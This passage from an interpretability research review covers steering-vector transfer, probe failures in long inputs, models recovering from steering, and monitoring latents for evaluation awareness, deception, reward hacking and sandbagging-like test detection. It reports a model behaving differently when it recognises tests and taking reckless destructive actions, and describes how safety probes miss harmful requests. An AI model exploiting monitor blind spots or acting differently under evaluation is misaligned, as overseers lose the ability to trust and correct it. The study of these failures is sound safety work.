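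Oozeer and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Bello and colleagues, they mainly used a non-linear autoencoder as the map and had mixed or negative results with a simpler map made of a matrix and an offset. So the simpler map may not be enough for every pair of models.

### What a map leaves behind

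Model stitching tests a map between two models on text prediction as a whole instead of on one vector. The early layers of one model process a text, the map converts their activations, and the later layers of the other model finish the prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted maps in both directions between neighbouring sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and penalised each map for failing to undo the other. They used 180,000 samples of unlabelled English web text.

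Gemma 2 2B alone had a prediction loss of 2.52, and Gemma 2 9B alone had 2.36 (lower is better). Starting in the 9B model and finishing in the 2B model raised the loss to 2.73, and going from the 2B model to the 9B model raised it to 3.28. Going from small to large did worse partly because the small model's activations have 2,304 numbers and the large model's have 3,584, so the converted activations can fill only a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger space. A vector from the small model can't steer anything that the large model represents outside that part.

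The researchers then converted vectors that make a model reply in another language. They counted how often the 9B model's replies to 163 English prompts were in the intended language:

| Language | Native 9B vector | Vector converted from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The French result probably reflects a poor native vector, since the 9B model can be steered into French. For Greek, both models have an effective vector of their own, but the converted one hardly works. The researchers found that transfer was better for languages that appear more often in the web text they used to fit the map. That text contained little Greek, so errors in Greek had little effect on the fit. A failed transfer can therefore result from a poor map, and doesn't show that the second model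 lacks the direction.

When the researchers transferred vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat models, the results were weaker. They suspect this is because they read these vectors at the end of the chat template, whose special tokens never occur in web text. Most refusal directions are read from the same place, so they could have the same weakness. Bello and colleagues included chat data when fitting their chat map, which may have helped their refusal vector to work.

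Some kinds of information transfer more reliably than others. Chen, Merullo and colleagues divided the latents of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder into structural ones, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, which respond to what the text is about. The structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Refusal, truth and persona directions are presumably closer to the semantic kind, so successfully transferring one of them is weak evidence that another will transfer.

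### Maps made from the vocabulary

A researcher can also fit a map between two models without running any text through them. The vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next token lie in the same space as its activations. If the two models share a vocabulary, these output vectors can be paired token by token.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a matrix to 100,000 such pairs and used it to convert steering vectors. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had similarly used word embeddings to move a steering matrix from GPT-2 large to models with between 124 million and 6 billion parameters.

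Lee, Weber and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility, sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model. In most cases, the larger model's choices between two answers changed with steering strength much as they did with its own vector. But some of the refusal questions ask for the model's opinion on matters such as whether there is a God, and the "refusal" answer politely declines to give one, so success on these questions doesn't establish that the vector controls refusal of dangerous requests.

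Surprisingly, a map fitted at the model's output also works in its middle layers. The researchers' explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector added early can survive to the end and promote particular tokens there. As evidence, the tokens whose output vectors were closest to a "short-sighted choices" vector from the 8B model included "simpler", and after the vector was converted to the 3B model, the closest tokens included "simpler" and "immediate". The method should work best for vectors that act by promoting certain words. There is less reason to expect it to work for a truth direction that later layers use in further computation.

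The vocabulary method needs no new data, but the two models must share a vocabulary and have similarly arranged output vectors. In the Gemma 2 family, the angles between token vectors differed considerably across model sizes. General linear maps don't have to preserve angles, however, and Bello and colleagues moved vectors between two Gemma 2 models with a map fitted on activations. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used the vocabulary method to move a probe vector from a model trained on one task to a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters.

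### When the map contains the answer

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven concepts across model families, using chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. To convert vectors from one model to another, the researchers used least squares to fit a matrix to the activations at the last token of each text, so the models didn't need the same tokenizer. Converted vectors worked about as well as vectors made on the target model, and often slightly better.

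In the main experiment, however, they fitted each map on the same contrasting texts that defined the concept. Suppose a researcher fits a map on two texts. A happy one produces (1, 0) in the first model and (5, 2) in the second, and a sad one produces (0, 1) and (3, 7). A matrix with columns (5, 2) and (3, 7) fits both perfectly. It converts the first model's happiness vector, (1, −1), into (2, −5), the second model's own difference in means. A map fitted this way would match that difference whatever numbers the second model produced.

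The same problem arises with more texts. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every linear function of the first model's activations. If one of those functions reproduces the happy and sad labels exactly, the errors have the same average on the happy texts as on the sad ones, and the first model's difference in means converts exactly into the second model's. The result is the same as deriving the vector again on the second model, and it can occur even if the two models organise the concept quite differently.

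This probably explains why the converted and native vectors matched so closely. It would also explain the surprising finding that a vector from Qwen2 0.5B had a stronger effect in Qwen2 7B than in the small model itself. If the map reproduces the large model's own vector, the weaker effect in the small model won't carry over.

Huang and colleagues ran three controls. Converting the vectors with a random matrix, or adding them without conversion where the models had the same width, generally pushed the answers towards 50%, which is guessing. These two controls show that an arbitrary vector isn't enough, but they can't detect the problem with the fitting texts. The third control can, because it fits the map on texts about a different concept:

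| Concept | Steered model | Source of vector | No steering | Native vector | Map from same concept | Map from other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Llama-2 | Qwen2 7B | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| Short-sighted choices | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2 7B | 61.9% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 87.8% |
| Refusal | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2 7B | 76.6% | 82.5% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Happiness (0–10) | Qwen2 7B | Llama-3.1 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
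| Happiness (0–10) | Qwen2 7B | Llama-2 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Fear (0–10) | Llama-2 | Qwen2 7B | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.6 |

When the map between two models is fitted on texts for a different concept, some vectors still work almost as well, and others lose nearly all their effect. Of the 108 comparisons with these maps, 22 were worse than no steering, compared with 10 for maps fitted on the same concept, although many of the shortfalls were tiny. The successes are evidence that models from different families share some structure, because the maps were fitted without examples of the concept. The failures are harder to interpret, because a map fitted on one narrow set of texts may be a bad map. The one fitted on the Greek vector's texts, for example, worked badly even for Greek.

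The best test is therefore to fit the map on broad, unlabelled text unrelated to the concept, then check the converted vector on fresh prompts. By this standard, the Gemma refusal result is stronger evidence than the closer matches between Llama and Qwen. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use software tools, fits its small-to-large maps on benign inputs only. It also reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variation before fitting, which makes the map less able to fit noise.

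A second useful control is to shuffle how texts are paired between the models, as Gröger and colleagues do for similarity scores. If a vector converted using the shuffled pairs still works, its success can't depend on a correspondence between the models. Researchers should also check that a converted refusal vector changes refusal more than unrelated behaviour. These controls matter even more for a non-linear map, which is more flexible and so can more easily turn one model's activations into whatever works in the other.

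### Directions found in only one model

A crosscoder can also translate vectors between models, because each shared latent has one vector in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched up stretches of text. They used 100 million pairs of activations, half from chat data and half from general text.

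They then derived persona vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy in Llama. To translate a vector for Qwen, they found the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and took a weighted average of those latents' Qwen vectors. No latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any persona vector, so the crosscoder hadn't learned the personas as single latents. Judging by example replies, the translated sycophancy vector affected Qwen much as the original affected Llama. This is one of the few tests of a persona vector across separately trained families, but it needs behavioural measurements on many prompts.

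The researchers mainly wanted to find what the models don't share. An ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared latents, because one shared latent can reduce the error in both models at once. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for latents that only one model could use. In artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

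To check a latent in real models, they converted its vector with a separately trained linear map, steered both models, and had another model rate how similar the effects were. Several latents had the maximum score for exclusivity:

- Qwen3-8B had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up produced propaganda, and turning it down produced franker answers about Tiananmen Square.
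- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one for American exceptionalism.
- GPT-OSS-20B, which they compared with a DeepSeek model, had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

The copyright latent matters most for refusal vectors. If one developer has taught its model a kind of refusal that another developer's model lacks, converting the second model's refusal vector won't reproduce it. Similarly, a monitor moved from an old model to a new one could miss whatever the new model has learned since.

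However, an exclusive latent doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, Llama may encode the Party's positions without having a separate direction that makes it argue for them. A poor map could also produce the maximum score. The search is unreliable too, since across five training runs the Party latent appeared every time and the American one four times, but latents for narrower topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. Most of the latents that the crosscoder labelled exclusive corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the crosscoder as a first screen.

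### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that separately trained neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. As vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as similar to each other, even though one kind processes images and the other text. On this view, mapped transfer works because both models represent the same world, and it should become easier as models improve.

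The evidence that models' representations become more similar as the models grow is disputed. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds the link between performance and similarity only in a measure of shared nearest neighbours. Shared neighbours are not enough to transfer a steering vector, because two models can both place Paris close to Lyon without any single matrix relating their activations.

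*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". This claim is demanding and easy to refute if the transform must be a rotation, but if it can be any function, almost any two models that distinguish the same texts will satisfy it.

Other critics accept the similarities but reject the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the supposed endpoint is a probability distribution over events in the world, which isn't a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs whenever there is a horse, but also when there is a cow on a dark night, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow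 on a dark night". This would remain true even if two models shared the state and agreed perfectly.

A truth direction may track what is commonly believed instead of what is true. A map between two models would still convert that direction, and the converted vector would pass every test that uses simple facts. Successful transfer is good evidence that two models represent the same distinction, but researchers still have to find out which distinction it is.

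Shared training data is also a simpler explanation for most of the successes. The two Gemma models come from one developer and have the same tokenizer, as do the Llama 3 models. The transfers between Llama and Qwen are stronger evidence, but those models also learned from large amounts of internet text. None of the experiments compares models trained on deliberately different data, which would help to show how much of the transfer is due to shared training text and how much to the models learning about the same world.

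### Mapping an old vector or deriving a new one

If a team needs only one vector, deriving it again on the new model is usually easier than converting the old one. Arditi and colleagues' method needs 256 instructions and a set of validation prompts. Even at 100 tokens per instruction, the extraction takes about 26,000 tokens, while Bello and colleagues ran 10 million through both models to fit a map, roughly 400 times as many. The new vector can also use directions that the old model didn't have. A converted vector should be tested on labelled prompts anyway, and the team could use similar prompts to derive a new one.

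Fitting a map is more worthwhile when there are many vectors to move, because one map can convert them all. In Chen, Merullo and colleagues' Pythia experiments, fitting the maps took about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, while training a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of vectors, took 1.2 × 10¹⁷, nearly 90 times as many. The converted autoencoder wasn't good enough to use directly. In Gemma, it left 42% of the variance unexplained, double the original's 21%. But in Pythia, starting from the converted autoencoder reduced the training needed to reach high accuracy by 30% to 50%.

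Mapping is also useful when a team can't repeat the original extraction. The labelled examples may be confidential or lost, or they may have taken experts months to collect. The old model may also show a behaviour that the new one doesn't. For example, researchers may have fine-tuned a small model to be misaligned and want to look for the same direction in a larger model without making it misaligned too. In these cases, the team should fit the map on broad text that includes the chat format and the kinds of content the vector concerns. They will still need some independent examples of the behaviour to test whether the converted vector works.

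## Do probes and steering still work in the largest models?

Probes can still extract useful information from the largest models that researchers have tested, and adding a vector to the activations still changes what those models write. But both methods are less dependable than their average results suggest. A vector that works on average can have the opposite of the intended effect on many individual prompts, and one 70-billion-parameter model sometimes recovers from steering while researchers are still applying it. Google's probes for Gemini missed nearly all the harmful requests inside very long inputs until researchers changed the probes or their training data.

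Probes and steering can fail separately, and the evidence for probes is more encouraging than the mixed evidence for steering. Cooney and colleagues retrained their deception detectors for each of 31 open models with up to 1 trillion parameters, and the detectors did better on more capable models when prompts induced the lies.

### The same vector can backfire on other prompts

Most steering studies report an average over many prompts, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts. They made vectors for 40 sets of questions, mostly about personas and attitudes, in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the trait. They added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the vector, measured how strongly the model preferred the trait answer at each multiple,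 and fitted a line to the results. The slope of that line is the vector's "steerability".

Suppose the slope is 3 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The average is 1, so the vector appears to work, but it has the opposite of the intended effect on the second half. Tan and colleagues found something close to this in several datasets, where the vector had the opposite effect on almost half of the prompts.

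One cause of the variation in how well steering worked was whether the trait answer was labeled "A" or "B". The trait answer was "A" as often as "B" in the examples used to make the vector, so the vector shouldn't have encoded a bias toward either letter. Steering still worked better with one letter than the other, and which letter depended on the dataset. In some datasets, most of the variation had no identified cause.

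The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen. The rank correlation was 0.77 with ordinary prompts and 0.59 when extra instructions encouraged or discouraged the trait. Tan and colleagues suggest that different models may organise concepts in similar ways. Another possible explanation is that some datasets contain unclear examples of their trait, which produce a poor vector in any model. In either case, examples that produce a poor vector in one model will probably cause trouble in the next. The result isn't evidence that vectors transfer between models, because the researchers derived every vector in the model they steered.

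The vectors also tended to carry over better to new prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This relationship was weak, but it is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering succeeds more often when the activation differences within pairs of examples point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two behaviours are clearly separated. Suppose two pairs have differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their average is (2, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.55 with it. Two pairs with differences of (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2) have the same average, but each has a cosine above 0.99 with it. A team that re-derives a vector can calculate these cosines from activations it has already collected, which can help it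 spot a bad vector early.

### Does steering weaken as models grow?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported that it does. They derived refusal vectors at every layer of the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then steered one layer at a time and measured how much the model's preference for a refusing answer changed. The largest change shrank as the models grew, and they fitted it with the curve

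y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x),

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. So nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and there is hardly any over the following fivefold increase in size. The curve also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so a close match says little about its shape.

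Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models weakens the vector's effect, but they didn't test this. They also describe adding or subtracting each vector at a single strength, so the larger models may need stronger steering. Steering away from refusal had a bigger effect than steering towards it in all three models. Ali and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which leaves little room for more refusal. A model that already picks the refusing answer 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

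Other results don't show a general decline. Arditi and colleagues' refusal vectors were weaker in the larger Llama-3 model but not in the largest Qwen model, and several of Marks and Tegmark's truth directions had more effect in the larger LLaMA-2 model. Researchers have since changed the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B by steering it along the Assistant Axis, and of GPT-4o by steering it with its persona latents. Size alone doesn't make a model immune to steering, but none of these studies measured how the required steering strength grows with model size within a recent family.

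### Recovering while the steering continues

Larger models might resist steering more actively. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain 38 everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while adding the vector of a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a reasonable explanation of probability with a stray reference to optics.

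The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with around 90 for unsteered answers. Another model split each reply into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of replies, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all replies. Such improvements occurred in less than 1% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

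The model can restart without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those cases. Under steering, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about 50% of those cases. The model can apparently correct itself just by processing the irrelevant text already in its answer, and steering makes the correction harder.

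What happens afterwards is more puzzling, because the vector is still there at every token. The researchers scored how relevant the steered model's continuation was from three starting points:

| Text before the scored continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text of the same length therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism, or just from the wording of the correction, which may contain more information about the question than generic on-topic text does.

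Some evidence suggests that the model's internal latents contribute to restarts. Removing 26 latents that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic replies cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing matched random latents didn't reduce successful recovery. But about half of the 26 latents were more active when the text was on topic, so they don't simply detect irrelevant text. Telling the model to get back on track whenever it went off topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7%.

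The comparison between sizes is weak because the models differ in architecture and training, and the researchers added the vectors at different depths. They steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%. They chose the earlier layer because it gave more interpretable recoveries, but steering earlier also leaves more layers in which the model can correct the effect. They counted only explicit restarts, so a model got no credit for drifting back to the question without comment.

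The study also doesn't test refusal or persona vectors. McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract latents, such as one for politely rejecting a request, so that off-topic text would be easy to recognise. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced nearly the same recovery rate as the latents (3.6%), but these vectors also push the model towards a topic. Refusing a harmless request doesn't take the model off topic, so there is less to prompt it to start again.

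### Detecting an injected concept

Restarts happen after a model has produced the wrong text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report a change to their activations before it affected their writing. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added a vector for one of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept correctly, and reported the injection before using the word.

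Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. At low strengths it usually detected nothing, and at high strengths it produced text about the concept or gibberish.

Lindsey added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the usual answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. This suggests the vectors weren't simply making it more likely to answer yes. He also let the model talk about any topic it liked if it had detected nothing, so that it didn't need to claim a detection to bring up the concept. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

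Detection depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies looked like genuine detections. The model detected random vectors only when they were larger than concept vectors, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, but tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injection and grades detection separately from naming what was injected. Separate grades are useful because a model could correctly report a change and then make up what it was.

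Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. Among the other models, more capable ones did not reliably do better, and the base models succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms. Post-training seems to matter at least as much as size.

Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so it might also detect vectors for character traits. This seems to conflict with McKenzie and colleagues' observation that models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal, but the two tests measure different abilities. A model can report an injected concept when asked and still fail to correct a reply that the concept has influenced.

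In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's vector became more prominent in their activations, and it stayed above its usual level even when he told them *not* to think about the word. This happened in every model he tested. A probe may therefore respond to a concept that an instruction has raised, even if the concept is unrelated to what the model is writing.

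### Steering as a causal test

Recovery, in which later layers partly undo a change to the activations, can make a steering experiment miss a direction that the model uses. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along some direction is above 2, and a researcher adds 3 to that activation on a harmless request, where it starts at 0. If later layers then reduce it to 1, the model doesn't refuse, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the direction has nothing to do with refusal.

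Detection creates the opposite risk, that researchers will mistake a model's reaction to tampering for the effect of the concept they added. If adding a "deception" vector makes a model's replies more guarded, the model may be using the direction as the researchers assume, or it may be responding to an unusual activation that never occurs in ordinary text.

Neither problem is common enough in these studies to cast doubt on the large effects. A 3.8% recovery rate can't explain why a vector makes a model refuse every harmless request. Recovery matters more when the differences between models are small, since a vector could look weaker in a larger model either because the direction plays a smaller role or because the model recovers more often.

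Researchers can separate these possibilities by scoring the start of each reply apart from the rest, and by reading later layers to see how much of the added vector is left. They can also compare the vector's effects with those of vectors for unrelated concepts that disturb the model equally. Ablation can't fully replace these tests, because later layers may also compensate when part of a model is removed. Researchers can avoid tampering with the model by changing the prompt instead. If the strength of a direction and the model's behaviour change together across ordinary prompts, that supports the steering result, although the prompt may also have changed other things.

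### Probes in Gemini

The best public evidence about probes in a deployed frontier model comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are closer to Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction than to a refusal direction, because they classify the request rather than predict what the model will do. Such requests are hard to detect because ordinary security work uses much of the same language.

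They tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training data. Short harmful requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000. The last column is a weighted error that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily:

| Detector | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error |
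|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows, trained on short inputs | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
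| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The worst failure happens because the probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose ten tokens of a request score 5 each and all other tokens score −0.1. In an input of 100 tokens the average is 0.41, so the probe flags the input. In an input of 100,000 tokens the average is about −0.1, so the probe does not flag it. The direction still separates harmful tokens from harmless ones, but averaging their scores no longer detects the request.

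Scoring an input by its highest-scoring short passage fixes this but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If one harmless ten-token window in 10 million triggers the probe by chance, an input with 900,000 windows has about a 9% chance of a false alarm. The simple linear probe that used the highest running average flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs.

Kramár and colleagues found two remedies, both of which involved training a new probe and left Gemini unchanged. The first was to add long inputs to the training data, which made training 22 times as expensive, mostly because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The second was to keep the short training data and use an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, with averages over ten-token windows. This windowed probe nearly matched the one trained on long inputs, though it still missed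 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns.

They trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Picking a good seed helped much less than picking a good architecture. They also used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of cases, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything, although the error bars were wide.

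The better probes pass each activation through a small non-linear network and use several attention heads, so their success doesn't show that a single direction is enough. The study covers one kind of misuse, and its probes monitor only what users send, not what Gemini writes. It shows how probes perform when the inputs change, but its main results all come from one model, so they leave open whether the same probes would work on the next version of Gemini. Duan and Shire and Kim examined such changes to the model, but only in small models.

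### Latents in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards since 2025 include evidence from inside the models. Much of it concerns evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could behave worse in ordinary use.

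Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* found that such representations became more prominent during training. When the researchers inhibited them, some of the model's safety-relevant behaviour changed, but it remained at least comparable to that of earlier Claude models. Individual features explained only a small part of why the model mentioned being tested, or misbehaved, in some trials and not others. As with Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, influencing behaviour is different from predicting it. Anthropic also points out that the model isn't necessarily being strategically deceptive, since recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles.

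Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6 using sparse autoencoder latents, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs (which trace how features contribute to an output). The researchers again inhibited evaluation awareness. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful system prompts and misuse, but other results hardly changed.

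This could mean that Opus 4.6 would be easier to misuse in deployment than in tests. But the model may also use its representation of being tested to recognise suspicious requests. Inhibiting that representation would then damage a safeguard that also operates in real use, and the experiment would overstate the difference between tests and deployment. Other steering experiments have the same ambiguity, and here the answer has practical consequences.

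The work on Claude Mythos Preview (2026) is clearer about where the latents came from. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that model's card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a snapshot of Mythos Preview from post-training, at about two-thirds of the model's depth, so Anthropic derived a new set of latents for this model. They had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled post-training transcripts and flagged them using latents for deception, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), evaluation awareness and distress. This monitoring tracked the latents' activity through training, but it doesn't establish whether their directions stayed the same.

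The Claude Opus 4.7 card describes the same kind of probing as an established procedure. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal representations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Its written reasoning was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and didn't always mention when the model was aware of being evaluated. Both findings make activations more valuable as evidence, provided that the latents mean what their labels suggest.

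OpenAI's system cards give less detail than Anthropic's, which Zvi Mowshowitz complains about in *GPT 5.5*, his review of the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI's research paper on persona latents in GPT-4o describes the selection procedure and controls at much greater length.

### What closed weights prevent outsiders from checking

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, because the five models are open and the code is public. Outsiders can't repeat experiments on Claude or Gemini this way. They can't retrain an autoencoder with another seed to see whether a latent reappears, check the latent's label against fresh text, or steer with label-swapped vectors, which gave a much stricter baseline than random vectors in SteerCheck.

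Comparing successive models is harder still. Anthropic reports evaluation-awareness representations in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show that the two models use the same direction. To test whether the older vector works in the newer model, an outsider would need the vector, both models' activations on the same texts, and a way to steer the newer model. Anthropic could run that test internally and, without releasing any weights, publish the cosines, the effects of control vectors, and how accurately a learned map between the two models' activations works on new prompts.

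## Would these directions survive a large jump in capability?

No experiment has tested this directly. The models studied so far are all transformers trained largely on human text, and the gaps in capability between them are modest compared with the jump that worries some safety researchers. Repeating the extraction on a much more capable model will probably yield a direction that separates simple true statements from false ones. It's much less certain that this direction will track truth on questions people can't answer, where a monitor would be most valuable.

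### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that some AI system will eventually start to perform very well far outside its training, but that its alignment won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it produced hunger and a sex drive because they served that end. Humans became far more capable, but they didn't adopt the goal of leaving descendants, and they invented contraception.

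Soares argues that many training tasks reward accurate thinking, so they push a system towards the same general skills. He sees nothing comparable pushing it towards the goals its developers want, because a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal.

This argument is about goals, and a truth direction isn't a goal. If training rewards accurate thinking, a more capable model should still distinguish true from false. Refusal and the assistant persona are at greater risk of being lost, because a model can understand the world without them.

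In a follow-up post, Soares extends the argument to tools that read a model's knowledge from its internal state. He imagines researchers who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution and learn to decode the visual cortex. Their tools keep working up to the primates but are inadequate for a human's abstract reasoning about topology. He also expects many capability gains to come from outside gradient descent, just as humans accumulated technology through culture rather than genes. If so, a developer who retests monitors only after each round of training could miss the change.

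The evidence for all this is mostly an analogy between training and evolution. A commenter on the first post objects that the two differ in many ways, and that the analogy doesn't help unless someone works out which differences matter. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. Soares's prediction is hard to test early because he expects models to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, so directions that persist in today's models are not evidence against it.

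### When a model's concepts don't match ours

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more specific way for a monitor to fail. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. A plan can look good on camera because it protects the diamond or because it swaps the diamond for a fake. If the predictor foresees the swap, its internal state must represent it somehow, so the developers train a "reporter" to read that state and answer whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label.

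Two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person.

Truth probes have the same ambiguity. Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, the first tracking whether a statement is true and the second tracking whether people believe it. People are right about all the labelled statements, so the true ones average (1, 3), the false ones average (−1, −3), and a difference-in-means probe uses the direction (2, 6). A true statement that people reject has the activation (1, −3) and scores 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe mostly measures human opinion, even though the model represents truth and the probe is right on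 every labelled example.

The predictor's concepts may also differ from ours. It might record only what occupies each point in space, with no entry for "the diamond is in the room". That mismatch is mild, because a translator can check every point in the room. Christiano and colleagues call their worst case "ontology mismatch", where the best predictive model contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

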